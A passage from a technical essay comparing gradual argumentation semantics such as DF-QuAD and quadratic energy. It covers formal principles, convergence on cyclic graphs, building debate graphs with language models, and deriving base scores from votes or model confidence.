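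The cut-off reintroduces the insensitivity that the proposal was meant to fix. Two supporters of strength 0.5 lift a claim from 0.5 to 1. With ten of them, the claim is so far past the cut-off that an unanswered objection of strength 0.5 leaves it at 1. Alfano and colleagues nevertheless list their rule as satisfying all twelve principles they check, including some that they say DF-QuAD fails because of the same kind of insensitivity.

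They also ran the rules on 600 generated graphs in which E stayed near −2 while the number of supporters grew from 1 to 1,000. Under the three rules that use E, the claim's strength stayed about the same distance from its base score, whereas under DF-QuAD and the new rules it moved back toward the base score. This confirms that the rules behave as designed, but it can't show which behaviour is right.

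Alfano and colleagues' opening example, a debate about AI and employment, is less convincing. The claim has a base score of 0.5, one attacker with strength 0.9, and two supporters with strengths 0.1 and 0.2. DF-QuAD gives 0.19, quadratic energy 0.37 and the Euler-based rule 0.41. They report 0.62 for the MLP-based rule and conclude that existing rules can give opposite results, but the formula for that rule gives 0.35, so all four rules put the claim below its base score.

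### A reversed ranking

Real reversals are easy to construct. Let claims X and T both have a base score of 0.5. X has ten supporters and five attackers, all of strength 0.5. T has one supporter of strength 0.4 and no attackers.

| Semantics | High-street claim C | X | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0.70 | 0.515 | 0.70 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Euler-based | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
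| MLP-based | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Double-ReLU | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

DF-QuAD ranks T well above X, while the other four rank X well above T. They disagree because DF-QuAD saturates. X's supporting force is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 0.999, and its attacking force is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 0.969. Both are so close to the upper limit of 1 that they differ by only 0.030, even though X has twice as many supporters as attackers.

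With five supporters and no attackers, the difference between the forces is 0.969 and X scores 0.98. Adding one supporter and one attacker, both of strength 0.5, halves the product of shortfalls on each side, which halves the difference. Five such pairs divide 0.969 by 32, leaving 0.030. In general, a matched pair of strength s multiplies the difference by 1 − s. Under the rules that use E, a matched pair cancels and leaves the score unchanged.

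Amgoud and Ben-Naim's strict Franklin principle requires an attacker and a supporter of equal strength to cancel out. They list DF-QuAD as satisfying this principle, but DF-QuAD's formulas violate it. A claim with a base score of 0.5 and one supporter of strength 0.5 has strength 0.75, and adding an attacker and a supporter, each of strength 0.5, lowers it to 0.625.

There is a case for lowering the score, since two reasons for a claim and one against are less one-sided than one reason for and none against. The double-ReLU rule also lowers the score of the same claim, from 0.75 to 0.58. But DF-QuAD keeps moving the score back towards its starting value as arguments are added in the same proportion, which is hard to defend. Suppose supporters outnumber attackers two to one and every argument has strength 0.5. DF-QuAD gives 0.625 with two supporters and one attacker, 0.594 with four and two,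 0.515 with ten and five, and 0.5005 with twenty and ten. Quadratic energy gives 0.60, 0.75, 0.93 and 0.98 in the same cases.

T's one supporter needs a strength of only 0.031 for T to outrank X under DF-QuAD. Ranking by DF-QuAD strength can therefore put a claim that almost nobody has discussed above one that has done well in a long argument. This is a defect in any debate with more than a handful of arguments on each side, unless X's ten supporters are the same reason worded ten ways. In that case quadratic energy gives X extra strength for repetition, and DF-QuAD would too if nobody had attacked X. No formula can detect duplicates, so whoever builds the graph has to merge them.

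### Testing the principles

Researchers usually compare these rules by formal principles. Potyka and Booth, in *Balancing Open-Mindedness and Conservativeness in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation*, define the main ones by comparing groups of arguments. One group *dominates* a second if each argument in the second can be paired with a different argument in the first that is at least as strong. It dominates strictly if the first group also has an argument left over or a pair differs in strength. Arguments of strength 0 don't count.

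- *Balance*: if a claim's attackers and supporters have exactly the same strengths, the claim keeps its base score.
- *Monotonicity*: as in Baroni and colleagues' version, with domination deciding which group of arguments is stronger.
- *Strict monotonicity*: where the domination is strict, the strengths must actually differ.
- *Duality*: if one swaps a claim's attackers and supporters and replaces its base score τ by 1 − τ, its strength changes from σ to 1 − σ.
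- *Open-mindedness*: enough additional attackers of strength 1 bring any claim as close to 0 as one likes, and enough such supporters bring it as close to 1.

For claims with a base score strictly between 0 and 1, the rules compare as follows.

| Principle | DF-QuAD | Euler-based | Quadratic energy | MLP-based | Double-ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Monotonicity | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
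| Strict monotonicity | only if no attacker or supporter has strength 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Duality | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Open-mindedness | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

Amgoud and Ben-Naim give a counterexample to balance, the principle that equally strong attackers and supporters should cancel out. Somebody argues that restaurant Y must serve good food because restaurant X does and both are Italian. A supporter adds that the two use the same products, and an attacker replies that they have different chefs. Even if both additions are certain, the analogy seems weaker than before. An argument is like a chain, and breaking one link does more than reinforcing another. Amgoud and Ben-Naim do accept balance for a list of pros and cons, which is mostly what the high-street debate is.

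People probably do sometimes trust a case less after hearing a weak argument for it. Monotonicity rules this out, so no rule in the table can reproduce it. The principle still seems right as a model of how strong the case is, rather than of how an audience feels about it.

*Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) assesses DF-QuAD and quadratic energy for finding agreement between people in conflict, and distinguishes them by whether they satisfy strict monotonicity. Quadratic energy does, but DF-QuAD violates it when, for example, two attackers and one supporter all have strength 1. If every base score lies strictly between 0 and 1 and the graph is acyclic, no argument reaches strength 1, so DF-QuAD satisfies the principle too. Even then, it ranks T above X. An eleventh supporter would raise X's strength by about 0.0002, which is a strict increase but too small to show in any displayed score.

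The Euler-based rule violates duality, the requirement that attack and support have symmetric effects. Potyka shows that one supporter can raise a claim from 0.5 to 0.65, while an equally strong attacker lowers it only to 0.39. Worse, no number of attackers can push a claim below τ², the square of its base score, so debate can barely correct a base score that was a guess. In one of Potyka's examples, a hundred attackers of strength 0.9 lower a claim with a base score of 0.9 only to 0.81, whereas quadratic energy lowers it to 0.001.

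Amgoud and Ben-Naim made the Euler-based rule cautious to prevent a "big jump", in which one good supporter turns a poor argument into an excellent one. If the restaurant analogy has a base score of 0.1 and a supporter of strength 0.99, DF-QuAD gives it a strength of 0.991, even though the analogy is still loose. Quadratic energy gives 0.55 and the Euler-based rule gives 0.22. Quadratic energy seems the better compromise here because it limits the effect of a single supporter but still lets a hundred objections greatly reduce a bad claim's strength.

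Open-mindedness has two definitions in the literature. Potyka's original definition requires only that the combination step can reach both ends of the scale, and DF-QuAD meets it. DF-QuAD fails the stricter definition above because any attacker with strength above zero limits how far support can raise its target. As long as A1 keeps its strength of 0.4, no amount of support can raise the high-street claim above 0.8. Someone who thinks a good objection should always count, however many supporters a claim has, may prefer this cap.

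Potyka and Booth have doubts about open-mindedness for a related reason. Hundreds of film reviews that call the acting okay should not add up to the conclusion that it was great. Under quadratic energy, 500 supporters of strength 0.01 raise a claim from 0.5 to 0.98. DF-QuAD raises it even further, to 0.997. Potyka and Booth mistakenly state that DF-QuAD resists this effect because its aggregate cannot exceed the strength of the strongest supporter. In fact, two supporters of strength 0.5 already have an aggregate of 0.75.

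Their own remedy does work. It takes the strongest supporter and the strongest attacker, weights each by its side's share of the total strength, and subtracts. The 500 supporters then raise the claim only to 0.505. This rule also ranks T above X, by 0.70 to 0.58, because T faces no opposition and none of X's supporters is especially strong. That ranking is a drawback of protecting against floods of weak arguments, but a town that expects organised campaigns might reasonably accept it.

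### A few strong arguments or many weak ones

None of the five principles determines how two supporters of strength 0.5 compare with one attacker of strength 0.8, since neither side dominates the other. With a base score of 0.5, the debate lowers the claim's strength to 0.475 under DF-QuAD and raises it to 0.519 under quadratic energy. An attacker stronger than 0.75 outweighs the two supporters under DF-QuAD, but no single attacker can outweigh them under any rule that uses E.

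Amgoud, Ben-Naim and colleagues (2016), in *Ranking Arguments With Compensation-Based Semantics*, studied how to weigh the number of attackers against their strength in graphs that have only attacks and no base scores. Suppose claim K has one attacker, which nothing attacks, and claim L has three attackers, each weakened by a separate attacker that nothing attacks. One may rank K higher because it has fewer attackers, rank L higher because its attackers are weaker, or rank them equally because three weak attacks make up for one strong one. Amgoud and colleagues argue that no answer is best in general. For instance, when a decision rests on several criteria, three minor ones may together matter exactly as much as a major one.

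They therefore leave the choice to a parameter p. Each argument a gets a *burden*, where lower is better:

s(a) = 1 + ( Σ 1 / s(b)^p )^(1/p), summing over every b that attacks a

An argument without attackers has burden 1, so K and each of L's attackers have burden 2 for any p. L's burden is 2.5 when p = 1, which ranks K higher, and about 1.87 when p = 2, which ranks L higher. The two tie when p is log₂ 3, about 1.585.

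DF-QuAD has no such parameter, but the base scores have some of the same effect. If every base score in this graph is 1, K gets 0 and L gets 1, so the quality of the attackers determines the ranking. If every base score is 0.5, K gets 0.25 and L gets 0.21, so the number of attackers determines it. Quadratic energy favours K in both cases. Someone who cautiously sets base scores in the middle of the scale therefore makes DF-QuAD give more weight to the number of attackers, probably without intending to.

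### When the graph has cycles

Potyka uses the contraction principle to explain when repeated rounds of the formulas settle in a cyclic graph. If every round shrinks the largest distance between any two sets of provisional strengths by at least a fixed proportion, the strengths approach a single solution from any starting point. This is guaranteed if, for every argument, the number of attackers and supporters multiplied by the steepest slope of its combination step is less than 1. DF-QuAD's slope can come close to 1, so its guarantee covers only one attacker or supporter per argument. The Euler-based slope stays below 1/4, so its guarantee covers up to four. Quadratic energy fails to settle on the same two-argument graph as DF-QuAD.

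A flatter combination step converges more easily because it changes the scores less. Mossakowski and Neuhaus proved that rules that aggregate by addition can't all-purpose converge, meaning each fails on some graph, and they built the first rules that converge on every graph. One of these counts only the strongest attacker and the strongest supporter, then applies the Euler-based combination step. Potyka shows that under this rule no argument can end more than 0.25 from its base score. Another option is to divide DF-QuAD's aggregate by a constant. Dividing by 1.9 makes the two-argument graph converge, but it also shrinks every change in every other debate.

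The continuous version avoids this trade. In place of jumps, each strength moves smoothly towards the value that the formulas currently assign to it:

dσ/dt = u(σ) − σ

Here u(σ) stands for the strengths that one round of the formulas would produce, and every argument starts at its base score. Repeating the formulas in the ordinary way follows the same path in steps of length 1, which can overshoot. Potyka proved that the path always exists, that any point where it settles satisfies the formulas, and that acyclic graphs get the same scores as before. Potyka and Booth give an example in which four sources make conflicting claims about where and when somebody was born. Sources and their claims support each other, and incompatible claims attack each other. The scores oscillate without settling under ordinary DF-QuAD, but settle under the continuous version. Potyka and Booth know of no graph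 on which a continuous version fails to settle, but have not proved that none exists.

Ordinary repetition fails to converge often enough to matter. Rapberger, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation*, generated test cases in a formalism that builds arguments from assumptions and rules. When they translated these into ordinary argument graphs and applied existing scoring rules, the strengths converged in only about 70% of the scenarios, compared with 90% for a method designed for the formalism. Alfano and colleagues report that their scoring rules converged on at least 95% of 3,000 random graphs with up to 3,000 arguments each.

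Even a calculation that settles can be very sensitive to small changes in base scores. In the earlier example of two camps of ten arguments, where each argument attacks all ten on the other side, continuous DF-QuAD gives all twenty arguments a strength of about 0.128 if every base score is exactly 0.5. If the first camp's base scores are 0.501 instead, its arguments end near 0.5 and the other camp's end near 0. Rago and colleagues designed DF-QuAD so that small changes in the input would make only small changes in the result, but this is not guaranteed in a cyclic graph.

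## Building the graph and setting the base scores

The high-street debate used invented arguments, arrows and base scores. In a real debate, someone has to supply them before any semantics can run, and a bad choice can change a claim's score more than switching from DF-QuAD to another gradual semantics.

Participants on a debating website build most of the graph themselves, because people who post a reply usually know which statement they are attacking and link their reply to it. A transcript has no such links, and software has to find the arguments in the text, merge those that make the same point, decide which attack or support which, and give each a base score. In a third kind of system, a language model is given only a claim and writes the arguments for both sides itself.

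### Finding the arguments

Alfano and colleagues, in their work on extracting graphs from debate texts, begin with a language model trained to put tags around each argument and leave everything else untagged. This is the easiest step. The tagger has an F1 score of 0.92 against human annotators. (F1 combines the share of tagged passages that are correct with the share of correct passages that got a tag, and 1 is perfect.)

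Deciding how much text to put in one node is harder. *A Methodology for Incompleteness-Tolerant and Modular Gradual Semantics for Argumentative Statement Graphs* (Rago, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an argument that concludes humans cause climate change from two premises, rising CO₂ emissions and rising temperatures. An objection that CO₂ measurements are unreliable applies only to the first premise. Splitting the argument into two nodes would make DF-QuAD treat each premise as an independent reason, although the argument needs both. The paper's method keeps the argument whole, scores each premise separately and then combines the results.

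### Deciding what attacks what

Models are much less reliable at classifying relations. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 481 pairs of arguments from European Parliament debates, where each pair had to be labelled as attack, support or no relation. Without examples in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 74% of pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 68% and Qwen3 30B on 64%. Adding examples lowered Qwen3 to 45%. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model that other researchers had trained for this task on eight existing datasets, was right on 21%, worse than picking one of the three labels at random.

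Two human coders who knew EU politics classified each pair, and a third settled their disagreements. Overall agreement was 76.6%, so Sonnet came about as close to the settled answers as the coders came to each other. Newer models will probably score higher, but on data like these a higher score may partly reflect matching one defensible reading rather than another.

A small error rate can also produce many mistakes, because every pair of arguments needs checking. Cunningham and colleagues let a speech attack or support only earlier speeches, which halves the number of pairs to check. Even so, their largest debate, with 198 arguments, has 19,503 pairs. A model that wrongly linked 1% of them would add almost 200 false arrows.

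Alfano and colleagues looked for suspicious arrows in ten short debates that they had created. When they asked a model (Qwen2.5 7B) for the relation between arguments, 17.75% of the attacks it found were on the same speaker's own arguments, and 14.93% of the supports were for another speaker's. These figures fell to 7.17% and 1.08% when they instead used the probabilities that the model assigned to "attack", "support" and "unrelated", and drew an attack or support arrow only if its probability was higher than the other two combined. Some of the suspicious arrows may be correct, since people do concede points to opponents. The prompt also names the speakers, so the model's answers may depend partly on who is speaking.

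The choice of source text can distort a graph even if every arrow in it is right. Cunningham and colleagues built one graph from a debate's full transcript and others from AI-written summaries. A provision about continuing the EU's Better Regulation programme had a strength of 0.47 in the transcript graph and 0.89 in the graph from Haiku's summary, which kept three arguments for the provision and only one against. In the graph from Sonnet's summary, which kept six arguments against, its strength was 0.54. Part of the gap between the transcript and summary scores may come from DF-QuAD, which pulls scores towards 0.5 when there are many arguments on both sides, as there can be in a long transcript.

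### Merging copies

DF-QuAD treats every node as a separate reason. If somebody posts the same argument three times in different words, and each copy has a strength of 0.5, the copies have a combined strength of 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875.

Copying an objection can do even more damage, because replies to the original don't weaken the copies. In the high-street debate, R1 ("Most customers already walk") lowers the score of the objection A1 ("Shops lose customers who drive") from 0.8 to 0.4. If an opponent then posts A1 twice more in different words and nobody replies to the copies, each attacks with its full 0.8. The combined attack on the claim C rises from 0.4 to 0.976, and C's score falls from 0.70 to 0.41, although nobody has given a new reason against it. This can happen by accident, since several speakers in a long debate will often make the same point.

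*Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting* (Gorur, Rago and Toni, 2026) describes a program that merges such copies when it combines graphs that several language models have written about the same prediction. The program converts each argument into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts of similar meaning. It merges two arguments if their similarity is at least 0.5 and both attack, or both support, the same target. The merged argument keeps the replies to every copy. R1 would then answer all three versions of A1, and C would return to 0.70.

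A threshold of 0.5 worked best in Gorur and colleagues' early tests, but another debate may need a different one. If the threshold is too low, the program merges different arguments about the same subject, and if it is too high, the program leaves paraphrases as separate arguments. The program also merges two groups whenever an argument in one is similar enough to an argument in the other, so a chain of small differences can put quite different arguments in the same group. It also misses copies placed elsewhere in the graph, such as one that supports S1 instead of C.

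Merging also requires a single base score for the group. Gorur and colleagues tried the average and the maximum, and the average usually gave better forecasts. In an open debate, however, an opponent can exploit the average by posting a weak version of a good argument. If the original is rated 0.7 and the weak version 0.1, the merged score falls to 0.4. Using the maximum prevents this, but the group then keeps its highest rating even if that rating is too high.

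Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an argument's base score could depend on how often speakers put it forward. This makes sense in a parliament, where forty mentions may come from forty members, but it makes less sense on an open website, where one person may have posted all forty from different accounts.

### Where base scores come from

Base scores can represent different things. In their paper on premises, Rago and colleagues mention the authority of a source, the credibility of a premise and the importance of a goal. DF-QuAD can use any of these, but if one graph mixes them, it is hard to say what the result measures.

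The simplest choice is to give every argument the same base score, so that differences in strength come only from the structure of the graph. A false argument that nobody answers then counts in full. Cunningham and colleagues set the proposals under debate at 0.5 and all the speakers' arguments at 0.2, a value that gave reasonable results in their first experiments. A low value delays saturation, since ten arguments of 0.2 have a joint force of only 0.893. They also tried 0.15 and 0.25 and reached the same overall conclusions, but some figures changed considerably. For Sonnet's summary of one debate, the share of proposals whose strength was within 0.1 of their strength in the transcript rose from 37% at 0.15 to 59% at 0.25.

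Expert ratings work well when the expert can say what the scale means. The civil engineer could, having rated each argument about foundations by the criterion behind it. Most people find it easier to say which of two arguments they prefer than to choose between 0.6 and 0.7. Civit, Rago and colleagues (2026) study ways to turn such preferences into base scores in *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation*. A ranking alone doesn't determine the scores, though. Someone who ranks R1 last among the high-street arguments could mean 0.4 or 0.1, which would give C a score of 0.66 or 0.54 respectively.

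Base scores can also come from documents. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) present the ArgEval system in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*. The system uses a language model to turn clinical guidelines for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, into a general graph for each treatment. The model scores each argument using the guideline text, the statement that the argument attacks or supports, and the conditions under which the argument applies. For each patient, the program removes the arguments whose conditions aren't met. If a doctor changes a base score in the general graph, the change, right or wrong, carries over to every later patient to whom the argument applies.

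If the base scores depend on the credibility of sources, it is often better to add each source to the graph as an argument that supports the claims it reports. If a source is discredited, a single attack on it then weakens all those claims. If its credibility is recorded only in the claims' base scores, someone has to find and change each score.

### Votes

Leite and Martins, in *Social Abstract Argumentation*, added voting to Dung's graphs for debates on social networks. Their formula, as Eğilmez, Martins and Leite give it in *Extending social abstract argumentation with votes on attacks*, is nearly the plain share of votes in favour:

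τ = up / (up + down + ε)

Here ε is a very small positive number. It is there for cases such as two arguments that attack each other and have only upvotes. With base scores of exactly 1, any two strengths that add up to 1 would solve the equations. The ε brings the base scores just below 1, which leaves a single solution with both strengths near 0.5. (For graphs with only attacks, the rule that Eğilmez and colleagues use to compute strengths is the same as DF-QuAD's.)

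*Quantitative Argumentation Debates with Votes for Opinion Polling* starts from the middle of the scale and also counts the users who stay neutral:

τ = 0.5 + 0.5 · (up − down) / users

If there are no users, τ is 0.5.

Dupuis de Tarlé, Bonzon and Maudet (2022), in *Multiagent Dynamics of Gradual Argumentation Semantics*, who needed base scores for simulated debates, wanted a formula that never gives 0, as a safeguard against trolls. They use a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens towards both ends:

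τ = 1 / (1 + e^(−α · (up − down) / (up + down)))

They set α to 2.5, which keeps the score between about 0.08 and 0.92. When there are no votes, the fraction is undefined, and they require the score to be 0.5.

| Votes from ten users | Leite and Martins | Linear | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 for, 9 neutral | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| 6 for, 4 against | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
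| 1 against, 9 neutral | 0 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| 10 against | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |

Under Leite and Martins's formula, a new argument has no effect until somebody votes for it, and the first such vote raises its base score from 0 to almost 1. A single vote changes the sigmoid score nearly as much. Only the linear score changes gradually, because it divides by the total number of users. Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues restate the linear score with only the votes cast in the denominator, so a single upvote gives a new argument a score of 1.

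The sigmoid does little to protect an argument from mass downvoting. If ten users vote 6 to 4 for an argument and thirty hostile accounts then vote against it, the count becomes 6 to 34, and all three formulas give about 0.15. The sigmoid's floor matters only when the vote is nearly unanimous. If everyone votes and downvotes outnumber upvotes by less than about six to one, the sigmoid gives a lower score than the linear formula because it is steeper in the middle.

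The floor also helps anyone who floods a debate with bad arguments. Ten arguments that every user has rejected keep a base score of 0.08 each and a joint force of about 0.55. Under either of the other formulas they would have no force. A starting score of 0.5 has the same weakness before people have voted, since three new arguments that nobody has read have a joint force of 0.875. Leite and Martins's starting score of 0 prevents this, but it also gives a good objection no force until somebody notices it. As far as I know, none of these formulas handles both hostile votes and floods on an open website, so the site's operators have to decide which is the greater risk.

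Basing scores on votes also tends to count objections twice, because voters have usually read the replies to an argument before they judge it. In an example from Eğilmez and colleagues, the argument that smoking is a matter of free choice has 54 votes for and 66 against. They suggest that it may have been more popular until somebody replied that smoking is addictive. If so, the reply lowered the base score to 0.45 through the votes, and as an attack it lowers the strength further, to 0.14. Counting only the votes cast before the first reply would avoid this but discard most of the votes.

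The opinion-polling paper also uses votes to find gaps in the graph. If a voter agrees with a claim and with one of its attackers but with none of its supporters, the system treats the votes as irrational and asks the voter for a missing reason. For example, someone who favours closing the high street and accepts that shops will lose customers who drive, but doesn't expect cleaner air or more visitors on foot, must have some other reason. This works well for collecting arguments but protects poorly against hostile voting, because the system doesn't treat the votes as irrational when a user votes against every argument.

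### Asking a language model

When a language model has written the arguments, the same model is the obvious source of base scores. Gabriel Freedman and colleagues introduced the *argumentative LLM*, or ArgLLM, which writes one argument supporting a claim and one attacking it. At depth 2, it also writes a supporter and an attacker for each of those arguments. It gives every argument a base score, runs DF-QuAD and classifies the claim as true if its resulting strength is above 0.5.

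Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, compared four ways of obtaining these base scores. *Direct prompting* just asks the model how confident it is in the argument. The other three have the model produce ten responses and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty:

- *Semantic entropy* groups the responses by meaning and measures how widely the probability spreads over the groups.
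- *Eccentricity* uses a second model to judge how similar the responses are and measures how far they lie from a common centre.
- *LUQ* (Long-text Uncertainty Quantification) uses a second model to check how far the responses imply or contradict one another.

Zhou and colleagues ran three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o-mini) on three sets of 500 claims, at both depths, with the root claim's base score either fixed at 0.5 or estimated by the model. That makes 36 set-ups. Direct prompting was the most accurate in 25 of them and not significantly worse than the best in the other 11. LUQ came first in 10, including one tie, and the other two methods in one each, although semantic entropy could not run on GPT-4o-mini. (Estimating the root claim's base score usually raised accuracy too.)

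The method's largest lead came with GPT-4o-mini on one set of claims, at depth 2 with the root's base score set to 0.5. Direct prompting reached 76.4% there, LUQ 61.8%, and eccentricity 49.6%, which is about chance level. The method never trailed by more than 2.8 points. Its advantage was smaller on the Brier score, where it came first in 18 set-ups. The Brier score averages the squared gap between the final strength and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one).

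The comparison is somewhat unfair to the three sampling methods. Their raw results don't lie between 0 and 1, so Zhou and colleagues sorted them into 20 bins with equal numbers of results and spaced the bins evenly over that range. This produces as many very low scores as very high ones, however good the arguments are. The models were also small, and each set-up ran only once. Still, the result has a plausible explanation. If a model writes the same bad argument ten times, the responses agree perfectly, so agreement is a poor measure of an argument's quality.

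Direct prompting has a weakness of its own, which is that the scores bunch together. In one of Alfano and colleagues' debates, the model gave two of the seven arguments 0.9 and the other five 0.8. With so little spread, the base scores barely distinguish good arguments from bad. Alfano and colleagues therefore adjust each score by how predictable the argument's words are, given the text before it. They average the log-probabilities of the words, rescale the averages so that the least predictable argument in the debate gets 0 and the most predictable gets 1, and then compute

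τ = prompted score × (1 + predictability − average predictability)

with results cut off at 0 and 1. In that debate the standard deviation grew from 0.05 to 0.2.

They call the new distribution more meaningful, but they didn't compare it with human ratings. Predictable wording is also a doubtful sign of a good argument. The score of a remark that begins "We have clearly stated that" rose from 0.8 to 1, quite possibly because the remark repeats something the speaker already said, while surprising evidence would lose points. Under DF-QuAD, an argument with a base score of 1 brings the combined strength of its whole side to the maximum if nobody answers it.

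### True but beside the point

A statement can be true but irrelevant to the claim it is meant to attack. Eğilmez and colleagues illustrate this with their debate about smoking, in which a troll attacks "Governments should ban smoking" with "I like turtles". The crowd votes 19 to 1 for the troll's argument, which gives it a base score of 0.95. If only arguments have scores, this attack lowers the claim's final score to 0.02.

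Their remedy is to let people vote on the arrows too, so that the base score reflects whether voters think a statement is true and the arrow's weight reflects whether they think it bears on the claim. The arrow from the turtles to the smoking ban gets 4 votes for and 36 against, which gives it a weight of 0.1 and reduces the attack from 0.95 to 0.095. With the votes on all the arrows counted, the smoking ban ends at about 0.35, compared with about 0.39 if nobody had mentioned turtles.

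Without edge weights, a single base score has to reflect both whether an argument is true and how relevant it is to its target. ArgEval's model can give a true but irrelevant argument a low score because its input includes the target. That works in a tree, where each argument has one target. If S2 ("More people visit on foot") both supported the high-street closure and attacked the objection about drivers, one base score could not show that it mattered more to one than to the other.

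Votes on arrows are as open to abuse as votes on arguments. A hostile group that can't persuade anyone that a good objection is false can still remove its effect by voting down its arrow. Under Leite and Martins's formula, a new arrow starts with a weight of 0, so a new objection has no effect until both it and its arrow receive votes.

A language model can supply the weights instead. Alfano and colleagues take the probability of "attack" or "support" and subtract the combined probability of the other two labels. The three probabilities add up to 1, so a relation with probability p gets the weight 2p − 1, and an attack with probability 0.9 gets 0.8. The weight measures the model's confidence that the arrow is an attack, not how much the attack should count. "One florist will have to move her van" is plainly an argument against closing the high street, so its arrow would get a weight near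 1, however little her van matters to the decision.

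## What a strength score measures

DF-QuAD gives the high-street closure a strength of 0.70, but the formulas don't specify what that number measures. It could be the probability that the claim is true, a forecast of how far the debate will persuade people, the degree to which a reasonable person should accept the claim, or how well the claim withstands the objections people have made to it. A council needs to know which of these it is before acting on the score.

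### Probability of truth

The aggregation step resembles a probability calculation. If each supporter "succeeds" independently with a probability equal to its strength, the supporting force equals the probability that at least one succeeds, which is 0.8 in the high-street debate.

If the base score is 0.5, one can stretch this reading over the combination step as well. Let the claim be true when some supporter succeeds and no attacker does, let it be false in the opposite case, and toss a coin when both sides succeed or both fail. The probability that the claim is true is then

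v⁺(1 − v⁻) + 0.5 · [v⁺v⁻ + (1 − v⁺)(1 − v⁻)] = 0.5 + 0.5 · (v⁺ − v⁻)

and the right-hand side is DF-QuAD's formula for that base score. For the high street it gives 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70. With arguments on both sides and any other base score, the match breaks down, even if one biases the coin to the base score.

This is a very odd model of evidence, because it matters only whether a side has any success at all. With ten supporters and five attackers, each of strength 0.5, both sides have at least one success about 97% of the time. The outcome then depends on the coin, so DF-QuAD gives the claim a strength of 0.515.

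Bayesian updating, the standard way to revise a probability, counts every piece of evidence. It converts the prior probability to odds and multiplies them by each piece's *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a claim has ten pieces of evidence for it, each with a ratio of 1.5, and five equally strong pieces against it, each of which divides the odds by 1.5. The five opposing pieces cancel five of the supporting ones, and the other five multiply the odds by 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6, raising a prior of 0.5 to about 0.88.

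The inputs of the two calculations are not strictly equivalent. A strength describes how well an argument itself stands up, while a likelihood ratio describes how evidence bears on a claim. "It rained last night" may be certain and still have a ratio of 1 for the high-street closure. One could try to calibrate the two scales on a single argument. Under DF-QuAD, a supporter of strength 0.5 lifts a claim from 0.5 to 0.75, which corresponds to a ratio of 3. But if every supporter had a ratio of 3, Bayesian updating would take the claim to 0.996, and the gap between the two results would widen. The same supporter also lifts a claim from 0.1 to 0.55, a ratio of 11, and from 0.9 to 0.95, a ratio of about 2.1. In Bayesian updating the ratio does not depend on the prior, so no fixed conversion turns DF-QuAD's combination step into Bayesian updating.

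The MLP-based rule has the Bayesian form, since a supporter of strength s multiplies the claim's odds by eˢ. But the maximum strength of 1 gives a likelihood ratio of only 2.7, so even a conclusive proof could not raise a claim from 0.5 past 0.73. Getting meaningful probabilities requires using likelihood ratios as inputs and checking that the evidence is independent. If ten supporters all rest on the same traffic survey, multiplying their ratios greatly overstates the survey's weight.

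It is also unclear what a probability of truth would mean for a claim like "The town should close its high street to cars". Reading a score as a probability of truth suits predictions and factual claims better, where one can at least compare the scores with known answers.

### Persuasiveness

*Procatalepsis* is the practice of answering objections in advance, which often convinces people better than leaving them out. *A parametrized ranking-based semantics compatible with persuasion principles* illustrates it with a salesperson's pitch for a diesel family car. The salesperson says that diesel engines perform worse than petrol ones, but the difference is negligible with the new engines, and that the price looks high, but diesel engines last longer.

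DF-QuAD cannot reproduce this effect. If all five statements have a base score of 0.5, the recommendation of the car scores 0.5 by itself and 0.28 once the two objections and their replies are in the graph. Even replies that scored 1 would only bring it back to 0.5, because an attacker never makes its target stronger.

The same paper describes *fading*, in which audiences lose track of long lines of argument. It cites an analysis by Tan and colleagues of a Reddit forum for changing people's views, where arguments had no effect on others more than ten steps away. Whether DF-QuAD shows fading depends on the base scores. In *Reassessing the Impact of Reading Behaviour in Online Debates*, Thieyre, Beynier and colleagues (2024) lengthened a chain of attacks one argument at a time with every base score at 0.5, and each addition changed the first argument's strength half as much as the one before.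 At that rate, an attack ten steps away changes it by about 0.0005. With base scores of 0.9, the effect shrinks by only a tenth per step, so an attack ten steps away still changes the strength by 0.31.

One can also fit a semantics to recorded changes of opinion, as Pireaud, David and colleagues (2026) did in *Learnable Multi-Attribute Gradual Semantics for Predicting Persuasion in Argumentative Debates*. They took 600 debates from an earlier study of GPT-4's persuasiveness, in which people rated their agreement with a topic from 1 to 5 before and after debating it. A language model split each debate into statements, 27 on average, and identified which ones attacked or supported others. Models then rated the statements and these relations on 17 qualities, such as clarity and emotional appeal. The topic's base score was the participant's opinion before the debate. Training adjusted the weights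 and exponents in the semantics to bring the topic's final strength as close as possible to the participant's opinion afterwards.

The best learned rule correctly predicted whether the participant had moved between "against", "neutral" and "for" in 72.2% of 90 test debates. Always predicting no move would have been right in 61.1%, or ten fewer debates (p = 0.064). The 72.2% also overstates the method's accuracy, because it is the best test result from a search over hundreds of configurations. The same rule averaged 65.0% when Pireaud and colleagues retrained it from ten random starting points. The best fixed rule using all the qualities was right in 64.4% of debates, but a fixed rule that used one quality of the statements and one of the arrows was right in 71.1% without any learning. No learned rule predicted the direction or the size of the change significantly better than guessing the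 most common outcome.

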